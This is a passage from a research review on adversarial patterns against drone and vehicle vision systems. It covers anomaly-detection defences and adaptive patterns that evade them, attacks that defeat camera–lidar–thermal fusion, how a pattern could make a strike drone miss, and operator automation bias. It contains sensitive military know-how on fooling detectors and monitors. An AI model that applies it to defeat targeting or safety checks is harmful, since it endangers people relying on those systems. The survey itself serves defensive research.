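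VisionGuard, by Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), checks the vehicle's movement instead of the objects around it. A printed pattern rarely works in every frame, so a car approaching an altered stop sign may brake, release the brake and brake again. VisionGuard predicts the car's motion from its recent movement and compares the prediction with readings from satellite navigation and motion sensors. A large difference triggers a warning, and the software raises an alarm if the differences accumulate.

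VisionGuard detected every attack in simulated driving and in 30 outdoor runs with a small robot vehicle. It raised a false alarm in at most 3.3% of normal runs. When Han and colleagues ran PercepGuard on the same simulated attacks, it caught every false label but none of the hiding attacks, since a hidden object has no bounding box to check.

VisionGuard depends on attacks being erratic. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage whose effect changes smoothly with the viewing angle, so the false boxes move along a believable path and the driving software brakes unnecessarily. Such an attack would give VisionGuard fewer sudden changes to detect.

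### When the attacker knows about the check

*FlyTrap* tested its umbrella patterns against all three defences. It also introduced adaptive versions, in which the false box kept a person's proportions and shrank no faster than if the person were walking away. The table gives the share of cases in which each defence raised an alarm, averaged over the four open trackers.

| What the drone was following | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
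|---|---|---|
| Person without an umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Person with an ordinary umbrella | – | 66.3% |
| Person with a standard attack pattern | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Person with an adaptive pattern | 2.8% | 52.4% |

The adaptive patterns reduced PercepGuard's alarms almost to the normal level. Their average frame score was about 57%, compared with 53.6% for the standard patterns, so evading PercepGuard did not weaken the attack. The versions made to evade VOGUES scored about 48%, so evading that check weakened the attack slightly.

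The PercepGuard result applies only to the version that uses boxes alone. The *FlyTrap* team did not test the version that adds the vehicle's own speed, which Man and colleagues recommend for defending against adaptive attacks. The VOGUES result comes from a partial reconstruction, because the designers of VOGUES had not released the network that checks how body parts move and the team had to train a replacement. The team also had to adapt the defence, which was designed for many tracked objects, to a drone that follows one. The average of 52.4% covers results from 32.4% for MixFormer to 77.9% for one of the SiamRPN trackers. With that SiamRPN tracker, the adaptive pattern caused slightly more alarms than an ordinary umbrella.

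The test of VisionGuard simulated a drone following a person in a straight line. The attack raised no alarm at any setting, even those so sensitive that normal following raised one. One attack sequence of about 13 seconds is thin evidence, but the explanation is plausible. A single-object tracker favours boxes close to the previous one, so its errors and the resulting flight tend to be smooth. VisionGuard's designers had studied detectors, whose errors come and go from frame to frame.

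All of these defence tests used recorded video or simulation. Nobody has yet tested any of the checks on board a flying drone against a patterned umbrella.

### The cost of false alarms

VOGUES's alarm rate for adaptive attacks, 52.4%, is well above the 3.7% for normal following but below the 66.3% for ordinary umbrellas. The umbrella alarms make it less useful as a warning, because the trackers mostly coped with a plain umbrella and the alarms would interrupt a drone that was working properly. If the designer reduces VOGUES's sensitivity enough to stop the umbrella alarms, it will probably miss most of the adaptive attacks too, because it scores them as closer to normal than umbrellas.

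On a battlefield, nets, foliage, smoke and ponchos can act like umbrellas, hiding the wheels and limbs that VOGUES looks for, and soldiers use them whether or not anyone is attacking a tracker. Distance also makes these parts harder to detect. With the camera in the truck example, a one-metre wheel is about four pixels wide at 400 metres, which leaves little detail for a model of vehicle parts. False-alarm rates measured on roads and campuses therefore probably underestimate the rates in military use.

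When attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a surveillance system follows 1,000 vehicles, one of which carries an adversarial pattern, and uses a check with PercepGuard's original rates of 99% detection and 5% false alarms. The check would raise about 51 alarms, about 50 of them false. An analyst who investigates the first 20 and finds nothing may stop paying attention.

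What the system does after an alarm matters as much as how often alarms occur. A car can slow to a stop, as VisionGuard proposes, and a following drone can hover and ask its pilot to select the target again. But if a strike drone breaks off its attack, its targets have achieved their aim. A check that aborts the attack whenever something looks odd would give them a second way to defeat the drone, and an ordinary cover might be enough to trigger it.

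Some checks are also too slow for the last seconds of a flight. VisionGuard's alarms came 5 to 6.5 seconds into the simulated drives on average, and a little over one second into the outdoor run that Han and colleagues describe in detail. VisionGuard measures odd movement, so it can't detect an attack until the vehicle has reacted to it. PercepGuard is much quicker because it needs only five frames.

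### Strike drones

The drones described earlier, which keep heading for the target their pilot selected even after jamming cuts the video link, appear to use the same kind of tracking. Few details are public about their trackers or how they find a target again after losing it, and no public test has tried an adversarial pattern on one, so the comparison has to rely on how single-object tracking works in general.

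*FlyTrap* makes a following drone come too close to its target by shrinking the tracker's bounding box. This achieves little against a strike drone, which is meant to hit its target. If the box shrinks from a whole truck to a one-metre pattern on its door, the drone still hits the truck. To cause a miss, an attack has to move the centre of the box off the truck.

The pattern also has to take effect early enough to make the drone miss. A drone that can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared can shift its path by at most 2.5 metres in its last second and 10 metres in its last two. At 20 metres per second, it is 20 metres from the target with one second left and 40 metres away with two. The umbrella patterns worked well up to 20 metres. If the drone is aimed at the middle of a seven-metre truck, the end of the truck is 3.5 metres away, so a pattern that takes effect only at 20 metres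 cannot make it miss, but one that worked at 40 metres might. A faster drone would leave less time at either distance.

Losing the target is a more serious problem for a strike drone than for a consumer one. *FlyTrap* treats attacks that merely break the track as a temporary nuisance because the operator can select the target again, but no one can do so once jamming has cut the link. The software must then hold its last course, search a wider area or run a detector to look for a similar object. Holding course works against a parked truck but not against one that turns off the road. A wider search takes in neighbouring vehicles and decoys, the condition that the target-switching attack in *Banshee* exploits. Running a detector exposes the drone to hiding and appearing attacks, which a drone with only a tracker would avoid.

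A strike drone has an advantage over a following drone in checking its tracker, because it closes in quickly and its target has to grow in the image at a predictable rate. Between 100 and 50 metres, the parked truck's box should double from 116 to 233 pixels. If the box stayed at 116 pixels, the truck would have to be driving away at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The adaptive umbrella patterns got past PercepGuard by imitating a person walking away, which is believable for a consumer drone but not for one closing in on a parked truck at that speed. The same reasoning led Man and colleagues to add the vehicle's own speed.

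The check is less reliable when jamming leaves the drone without satellite navigation. The drone must then estimate its speed from motion sensors or the video itself, and gusts or evasive flying make that estimate less accurate. The check would also miss a tracker that has already switched to another stationary object at a similar distance. The box around a decoy 20 metres from the truck grows at nearly the same rate as the box around the truck, so only the switch itself would look implausible.

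## Comparing sensors: cameras, thermal imagers, lidar and radar

A thermal imager, lidar or radar may still detect a truck that a printed pattern hides from a camera. Whether the system reports the truck depends on how its software combines data from the two sensors and whether the attacker can mislead both.

Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points that traces the shapes of nearby objects. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It works through fog and darkness and measures speed directly, but it returns far fewer points and shows shapes only coarsely.

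### Early, intermediate and late fusion

In early fusion, the software combines the raw sensor data before detecting objects. It might merge a daylight image and a thermal image into one picture and run a single detector on it. A pattern in the daylight image then affects every calculation in the detector, and there is no separate thermal result to compare with the output.

In intermediate fusion, each sensor has its own neural network, which turns the data into features, numbers that describe edges, shapes and textures at each place in the scene. The software combines these features, and a shared network uses them to draw boxes around objects. An adversarial pattern seen by the camera corrupts only the camera's features, but once the features are combined, the shared network has no simple way to separate good ones from bad. In some designs, this also causes errors in detecting nearby objects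 that carry no pattern.

Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor and combines the lists of boxes. A pattern can remove the camera's box around the truck while the thermal imager's box remains. A rule or another network then has to resolve the conflict. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain that fixed rules are easier to debug and let engineers add safety measures, while a neural network can combine the data more deeply and may be more accurate.

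Concern for accuracy tends to steer designers away from late fusion. *Early versus Late RGB–Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection* (2026) reports that early fusion detected drones better on aligned images, while late fusion was useful when the sensors or frames were out of alignment. A designer who chose early fusion for its performance on aligned images would lose the separate sensor results that make an attack on one sensor visible.

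### Adding up the evidence

A common way to do late fusion is to add log-likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of a sensor's result is the probability of that result if a truck is there, divided by its probability if no truck is there. The odds of a truck are the probability that it is there divided by the probability that it is not. With natural logarithms:

Log odds of a truck = log of the prior odds + Σ log (P(result | truck) / P(result | no truck))

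The sum has one term for each sensor, and it is correct only if the sensors' errors are independent given whether a truck is present. Suppose tests without any attack gave these figures.

| Result | Probability if a truck is there | Probability if not | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detects | 90% | 5% | +2.89 |
| Camera does not detect | 10% | 95% | −2.25 |
| Thermal imager detects | 80% | 5% | +2.77 |
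| Thermal imager does not detect | 20% | 95% | −1.56 |

The system starts from even odds, which are log-odds of zero, and reports a truck when the probability reaches 90%, or log-odds of 2.20. If both sensors detect the truck, the log-odds sum to 5.66, a probability of 99.7%. If a pattern hides the truck from the camera, the sum is 0.52, a probability of 63%, and the system reports nothing even though the thermal imager detected the truck.

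The error comes from the 10% in the table, which describes a camera that nobody is attacking. If the designer knew that patterns hid trucks from the camera 80% of the time, a missing camera detection would count for only −0.17. The sum would then be 2.60, or 93%, and the system would report the truck. But a camera detection would also count for less, at +1.39 instead of +2.89.

Late fusion at least limits the damage, because a missing camera detection subtracts only 2.25, however strong the pattern is. The internal scores of a neural network often have no such limit, so one attacked input can outweigh two good ones. For example, if the software averages two scores of +3 and an attacked score of −20, the result is −4.7.

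### Either sensor or both

Many systems use a simple rule, reporting a target if either sensor detects it or only if both do. Suppose an attack hides a truck from the camera 80% of the time, and the thermal imager independently misses it 20% of the time. A system that needs only one detection misses the truck when both sensors miss it, which happens in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases. A system that needs both detects the truck in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of cases and misses it in the other 84%. The attack's 80% success rate against the camera alone is therefore five times the miss rate of the either-sensor system and slightly below that of the system that needs both.

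However, the either-sensor rule produces more false targets. The table uses the same sensors, adds a radar that performs like the thermal imager, and assumes that an appearing attack makes the camera report a false truck 80% of the time.

| Case | Camera alone | Either camera or thermal | Both camera and thermal | Two of three, with radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real truck missed, no attack | 10% | 2% | 28% | 7% |
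| Real truck missed, hiding attack on camera | 80% | 16% | 84% | 30% |
| False truck reported, no attack | 5% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| False truck reported, appearing attack on camera | 80% | 81% | 4% | 8% |

A third sensor allows a compromise between the two rules, though a hidden truck still escapes the two-of-three rule about 30% of the time.

These figures assume that the sensors' errors are independent. Under the either-sensor rule, dependent errors can help a hiding attack only to a limited extent, because the system cannot miss the truck more often than the thermal imager does. Even if every thermal miss fell in a frame that the camera also missed, the system would miss the truck 20% of the time instead of 16%. The main danger to this rule is an attack that raises the thermal imager's miss rate. If one object hides the truck from each sensor 80% of the time, the system misses it 64%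 of the time when the errors are independent and 80% when they coincide.

### Attacks on one sensor that defeat the fused result

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six camera-lidar models for self-driving cars through the camera alone. These models rely more on lidar because they have to place objects in three dimensions, so an attack through the camera seemed unlikely to succeed. The team digitally added patches to images from recorded driving data and left the lidar data unchanged.

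A patch on the target object worked against all six models. It lowered the average confidence score for the object from 0.728 to 0.156, a fall of 79%. The score from a camera-only model fell by 90%, so the intact lidar data helped rather little. Detection of other objects hardly changed.

The team also tried a patch on the road surface, meant to hide nearby objects. Mean average precision for all objects fell from 0.824 to 0.353 in one intermediate-fusion model and from 0.886 to 0.553 in another. The other four models were unaffected.

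In a physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed pedestrians with a printed patch and substituted the photographs for the front-camera images in 30 recorded frames. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The lidar data came from the original recording, which had other pedestrians in similar positions, so no lidar scanned the scene with the patch. A flat patch would probably not have changed the lidar data much. None of the six models used late fusion, which would have kept a lidar box even when the camera box was missing.

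Adding a third input does not solve the problem by itself. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022), a DARPA-sponsored study, Yang, Lin and colleagues built a detector that combined a camera image, a lidar depth map and a depth map calculated from a pair of cameras. They then made small digital changes to one input at a time. Average precision for cars fell from 93.5% to 14.3% when they changed the image, and to below 4% when they changed either depth map. Averaging the outputs of three separate networks did no better. Attacks made against a single-sensor model also worked on the combined system, so the attacker did not need to know how it combined its inputs.

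### Why fusion leans on one sensor

A network that learns from ordinary data gives most weight to whichever input best predicts the right answer. That training doesn't teach it to reduce the weight when the input is false. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues measured how uneven the reliance on each sensor can be by disturbing one sensor at a time in five camera-radar models, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances. The table shows how far the mean average precision of the two detectors fell.

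| Disturbance | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: strongest vertical motion blur | 25% | 25% |
| Radar: 70% of points removed | 3% | 3% |
| Radar: 50% extra false points | 2% | 7% |
| Radar: distances wrong by 200% | 4% | 8% |

The gap was wider in the distance models. In one, the weakest vertical blur raised the average error from 2.0 to 7.2 metres, while the largest radar distance error raised it only to 2.3 metres.

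Zhou and colleagues trace the difference to the design of the models. Because camera images are dense and radar data are sparse, the object detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects first, and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This filter discards most false radar points, so radar attacks had little effect. But when an attack makes the camera miss a car, the radar's correct echo from that car may also be discarded because it has no proposal to match.

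The camera disturbances were blurs and lens distortions, not adversarial patterns, and no common scale relates the strength of a blur to a number of false radar points. The undisturbed scores also differed between the camera and radar tests. The 25% may understate the damage, however, because the team altered only the front camera's images, and the cars that recorded the data had six cameras. Most of the strong disturbances brought RADIANT down to about 0.27 and CRN to about 0.35, perhaps because nearly all of the front camera's contribution was lost and the other five cameras supplied the remaining score.

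A sensor's importance in normal use also does not fully predict where a system is weak. Lidar matters more than the camera in the models that Cheng and colleagues tested, yet attacking the camera was enough to make them fail. It is safer to attack each sensor in turn and measure the fused result.

### One object that misleads two sensors

Comparing sensors helps most if an attacker cannot fool them together. Cao and colleagues challenged that assumption by changing the shape of a single solid object, which affects both the lidar points and the camera image. A printed pattern changes only colour, so it has little effect on lidar. They designed altered versions of three kinds of road object, including a traffic cone, to be invisible to the camera-lidar fusion in two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI.

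In 100 recorded driving scenes for each object, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with full knowledge of the fusion software, and about 75% of the time when the team transferred it between systems. The researchers then 3D-printed the objects, and a lidar on a real vehicle missed one of them in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature set-up with both sensors, the objects went undetected at 85% to 90% of 20 random positions. In simulation, an Apollo car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

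This is the clearest case of an attack that still works after sensor fusion and changes what the vehicle does, though the full-size physical test covered only lidar. The hidden object is also unusual because it conceals itself and the attacker was free to choose its shape. A truck's owner has much less freedom because the truck's shape is mostly fixed.

Visible and thermal cameras measure different radiation, but one patch can fool detectors using either. *CDUPatch* (2025) exploits the fact that surfaces of different colours absorb different amounts of heat, so a coloured pattern can also appear as a pattern of warm and cool areas. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) relies on the patch's shape instead, and reports that it evaded separate visible and infrared pedestrian detectors.

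Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative physical test, reported in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*. They made clothes that combined a printed pattern with areas that look cold to a thermal camera, and designed versions for early, intermediate and late fusion and for a pair of separate detectors. Five volunteers wore the clothes indoors and outdoors, at all angles and at distances of 2 to 15 metres. The team scored 5,220 pairs of images. The table shows how often each detector missed the person.

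| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Earlier unified patch, held in the hand | New clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 33.4% | 73.5% |
| Intermediate fusion | 19.6% | 33.3% | 76.5% |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 27.6% | 79.2% |
| Visible only | 9.4% | 21.0% | 61.2% |
| Thermal only | 11.6% | 22.2% | 64.4% |

No type of fusion protected the system. The adversarial clothes succeeded 99.6% of the time on average in digital tests and 71.0% in physical tests. Ordinary clothes account for about 14 points of the physical figure. The late-fusion detector missed more people than either separate detector, but the models and clothes differed between these results, so they do not show that combining the sensors made detection worse.

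If the visible and thermal misses in the last two rows were independent, a system using the either-sensor rule would miss 39% of people in the new clothes and about 1% of people in ordinary clothes. The true figure for the new clothes could be anywhere from 26% to 61%, depending on how often the misses coincide. The either-sensor rule still helps, but far less than it would against a pattern that affects only one camera.

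An attacker also needs to know something about how the system fuses its sensors. In digital tests, clothes designed for the early-fusion detector fooled the intermediate-fusion one 99.0% of the time, the late-fusion one 11.2% and the separate detectors 1.0%. But the same clothes fooled a different late-fusion detector 96.2% of the time, so the particular model seems to matter more than the type of fusion. A set of clothes that Zhu, Zeng and colleagues designed against all four types together fooled detectors it was not made for in 76% to 99% of cases.

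### Where fusion held

Attacks on one sensor often fail if they ignore the system's other sensor. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues studied lidar spoofing, in which a laser creates false lidar points so that a car appears where there is none. Earlier work had shown that spoofing fools lidar-only systems. Against three of the four camera-lidar models tested, it generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, because nothing in the camera image matched the false car. The fourth model was vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

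The same study shows how an adaptive attacker can get past the comparison. A single camera measures direction but not distance, so a car in the image could be anywhere along a line from the lens. The attacker can place false lidar points on that line, in front of or behind a real car, without contradicting the camera image. In more than 75 million simulated cases, these attacks defeated every model tested, including those that had resisted the simpler version. The attacker could create a false object for nearly 100% of targets 15 to 40 metres away.

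Hallyburton and colleagues counted a target as attackable if at least one combination of point count and distance worked, so the percentage applies to an attacker who happens to choose the best setting each time. They also used real equipment to place such points behind a car, but did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the spoofer and the target moving.

Cheng and colleagues tested road patches against six models, and the patches failed against four. This result supports fusion less than it appears to, because the camera-only model in the same test also resisted the patches, with its score falling only from 0.519 to 0.514. The four models may have resisted them because they rely mainly on the pixels of the object itself, with or without lidar.

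Yang and colleagues offer better evidence that a designer can make fusion resist an attack on one sensor. They added a small network that compares the features from the three inputs and estimates the probability that each one is inconsistent with the other two. The system computes four combined results, three that each leave out a different input and one that uses all three, and weights them by those probabilities. The table gives average precision for cars.

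| Attacked input | Standard fusion | Fusion that looks for the odd one out | Attacked input left out entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 90.6% | – |
| Camera image | 14.3% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Lidar depth map | 1.6% | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Depth map from paired cameras | 3.6% | 89.8% | 92.8% |

The defence lowered normal accuracy by about three points and performed nearly as well as a system set in advance to ignore the attacked input. It worked even against adaptive attacks that used full knowledge of the defence. The network identified the attacked input more than 93% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

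This method needs at least three inputs. If a camera and a thermal imager disagree, the disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which one to believe. The three inputs in this experiment were also not fully independent, because one depth map came from camera images. A printed pattern on a real car could alter both that map and the camera image, making the lidar appear to be the faulty input. Yang and colleagues tested only digital changes to one input at a time, and leave physical attacks and attacks on several inputs to future work.

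### Errors with a shared cause

Two sensors on the same mount view a truck from the same side, so a net, a branch or a smoke screen can block both, and a pattern on that side faces both. Sensors in different places would fail together less often, but the software would then have to match objects between the two views.

Training data can also lead visible and thermal models to make the same errors, because engineers often train them on paired images of the same scenes. If the collection contains no trucks under a certain kind of net, neither model has learned to recognise one, and both may miss it even without an adversarial pattern.

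Alignment is a less obvious link, because early and intermediate fusion assume that a given place in one image corresponds to the same place in the other. *LER-YOLO* (2026), a paper on detecting small drones, notes that a shift of a few pixels may separate the visible and infrared traces of a tiny target. In the truck example, if the drone turns at 10 degrees per second and the thermal frame arrives a thirtieth of a second late, the two images are about 10 pixels apart. At 100 metres, the truck's two boxes still overlap by 85%, but at 800 metres they overlap by only 22%, and a late-fusion system that matches boxes by overlap might treat them as two objects.

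In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of an attacker causing such a shift on purpose. One of the researchers works at an institute of CASIC, a Chinese state-owned missile manufacturer. One of the four image collections shows vehicles filmed from drones, and on those images a camouflaged pattern alone defeated a fusion detector called COMO in 44.2% of cases. Moving the vehicle slightly in the infrared image raised this to 60.2%, and further tuning raised it to 64.2%. COMO has a module for correcting misalignment, but such modules are generally designed for shifts of the whole image, not of one object.

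The experiment identifies a weakness but not yet a usable attack. Zhu, Ming and colleagues edited the infrared image by erasing the vehicle, filling in the background and pasting the vehicle back a little to one side. They compare the shift to timing differences between sensors in moving scenes, but no one has shown that a pattern on a truck can produce such a shift.

### Military combinations

Visible and thermal cameras are the military pairing closest to the published experiments. The clothing results suggest that a soldier could evade both at short range, but 15 metres is far below the distances at which a surveillance drone works. In the earlier tests from above, printed patterns lost much of their effect as they shrank in the image. A truck that has gone cold is harder for the thermal imager to detect. If cooling raised the imager's miss rate from 20% to 70%, the either-sensor system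 in the example would miss the truck 56% of the time instead of 16%, with no change to the pattern.

When a radar cues a camera, the radar searches a wide area and turns the camera towards anything it finds, and the camera confirms what the object is. If the system drops every object that the camera does not confirm, it requires both sensors, so a pattern that fools the camera is enough to hide the truck. If the radar track stays on the operator's display as an unidentified object, the pattern hides the truck's identity but not its presence. In the car models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the camera proposes objects first, so their result does not carry over directly to this arrangement.

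Radar also supplies the distance that a single camera lacks. If an object looks 15 pixels long and radar places it at 800 metres, it must be about seven metres long, which fits a truck. A one-metre picture of a truck would look the same size at about 110 metres, but a radar echo from that distance would show that it is too small to be a real one. This check works against small false targets, but not against full-size decoys or lidar-style spoofing in which the attacker falsifies the distance itself.

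Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed image from echoes that an aircraft or satellite records along its path. Printed ink has little effect at radar wavelengths, and the radar image often comes from a different platform, angle and time than the optical one. Errors in the two images should therefore be more independent than those of two cameras on one mount, and a decoy has to look right in both. The delay between the images makes the comparison much better suited to depots, radar sites and parked vehicles than to moving vehicles.

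A small drone with a single camera can't check its detections against another sensor. Two such drones could share what they detect from different angles, which would help against a pattern that works from only one side. But if both run the same model, a pattern that fools one has a good chance of fooling the other.

### How much evidence is public

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, April 2026) surveys 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on self-driving cars. Of these, 41 attacked the sensors' inputs, seven the processing and six the fusion step, with some studies counted more than once. Only seven of the 48 dealt with a system that combines sensors. The survey also found that many papers recommend fusion as a defence against the attack they describe without testing whether it would work.

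The number for fusion is small because nobody has tested most published attacks on fused systems, so more than six may threaten them. Cheng and colleagues showed that a pattern aimed at the camera's input can defeat the fused result. Khan and colleagues deliberately left out drones and other robots, so their count does not measure how much military testing is public or secret.

Most experiments on fusion report only detection scores for single frames. Cao and colleagues, however, ran a complete driving system in simulation, and Hallyburton and colleagues ran one in case studies with Apollo. The visible-thermal studies did not connect their detectors to a tracker or a vehicle, so they cannot show whether a person in the new clothes, missed in 70% to 80% of images, would also evade a system that needs to detect them in only a few frames. All the tests used research models or open-source driving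 software. The multi-sensor test vehicles of DARPA's SABER programme may provide the first chance to measure such attacks on military equipment.

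## Operator review

An operator can reject a false truck detection that passed every earlier stage, because the screen shows a box to check. A hidden truck has no box, so whether the operator finds it depends on what else is on the screen.

### Three kinds of oversight

An operator who watches the raw video can spot a truck that the detector missed, but one who sees only the detector's alerts cannot, however careful they are. A third kind of operator supervises an action already under way, such as a drone's final approach, and can stop or redirect it if the link works and there is still time.

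| Error | Operator watches raw video | Operator sees only alerts | Operator can stop an action under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden truck | Can find it unaided | Never learns of it | Has nothing to stop |
| False truck | Can reject it | Can reject it if the alert includes a clear picture | Can abort if the mistake becomes visible in time |
| Track jumps to another vehicle | Can notice the jump | May see a normal track | Can select the right vehicle again |

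Some systems mix these arrangements. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes a simulated reconnaissance mission in which one person received alerts from four drones and also saw their live video. If the machine missed a target, the person could photograph it and add it to the list.

Suppose a pattern hides trucks from the detector 80% of the time, and the operator confirms every truck the detector finds. An operator who sees only alerts finds 20% of the trucks. An operator who also searches the raw video and spots 60% of the unmarked trucks finds 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. If that operator comes to rely on the detector's boxes and spots only 20% of the unmarked trucks, the total falls to 36%. The attack's success rate against the detector is 80% in all three cases.

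### Searching for rare targets

The 60% in this example may be too high, because people often miss things that rarely appear. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most a tenth of images. It also cites miss rates as high as 95% for airport baggage screeners. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks contain a target. A military truck may be just as rare in hours of drone video.

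One remedy is to insert known targets and tell searchers afterwards whether they found them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that this reliably reduced misses, apparently because people came to expect more targets. The inserted targets probably need to look like the real ones, so practice on bare trucks might not help an analyst find trucks under nets.

An imperfect aid doesn't always help. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images, with and without an aid that was right 85% of the time. They were right 88.3% of the time on their own and 86.3% with the aid. Cutting the time per image from ten seconds to five lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, mostly because people missed more weapons.

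Half of those images contained a weapon, and the searchers had to uncover each image piece by piece with a mouse, so the percentages do not apply to drone video. The aid also missed only one weapon in 30, whereas the pattern in the example hides four trucks out of five.

Time pressure also affects how people use an aid. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The participants decided whether each pair showed the same person, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and then decided again. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

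The aid improved accuracy most when people had seen the faces for only two seconds. But when the aid was wrong, it made people less accurate at every viewing time, and on average people with the aid did worse than the aid alone. The aid made only two errors at each viewing time, a small sample for measuring how people respond to its mistakes. An earlier version of the experiment produced the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant.

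### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a suggestion, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was right.

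People changed their answers after about 23% of suggestions. Among those who received AI advice, the estimated rate was 19% for people least familiar with AI, 29% for those in the middle and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the middle group's higher rate to overconfidence, since people who know a little about AI may trust it without knowing its limits.

Many of the suggestions were right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5. People who can barely do a task alone have good reason to take advice, so the experiment is weak evidence about trained operators.

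*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

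Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets got 77% of practice answers correct, against 52% for the other group, although the estimates adjust for this. The error rates also come from the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide. An operator looking at a distant truck 15 pixels long would have much less detail to check.

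The cadets and the public also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure probably overstates how often they did so and how much they distrusted AI. The number of trials matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which people's first answer was already right and they had no reason to change it.

The experiment covers only one of the two errors an attacker might cause. Participants always received a suggestion before they could revise an answer, so Kahn and colleagues could not measure how often people fail to act when the machine gives no prompt, which is the error a hiding attack relies on. This error may be more likely the better an aid normally works. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with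 one whose accuracy varied.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Operator review can fail in combat even without an adversarial pattern or any other attempt at deception. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains the first case. As the Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait, the Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an identification request to the aircraft and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired.

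Several safeguards had failed by then. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were based on weapons worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent met them. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

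According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement. One operator's carelessness therefore does not fully explain the failure. An appearing attack that imitated an immediate threat to the crew could create the same pressure to fire before checking.

More reviewers would not necessarily have helped. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Reviewers who see the same misleading track are likely to make the same mistake.

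Ignoring a system's output can be as deadly as trusting it too much. When the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected that result under extreme stress. A general rule that operators should trust their equipment less would therefore be unsafe.

### Do people notice adversarial patterns?

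A pattern that fools a detector usually leaves the object recognisable to a person. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports an exception when people have almost no time to look. In the study, 38 people saw images for 63 or 71 milliseconds and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They made more errors when the researchers had altered the image to fool neural networks than when they had added the same alteration upside down. With unlimited time, people generally saw the right animal.

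In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found a small effect even without a time limit. Across three experiments, almost 1,200 participants saw two nearly identical versions of a picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. They picked the version that the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The paper's first experiment, which showed images briefly, seems to use the data from 2018, so it does not count as a separate replication.

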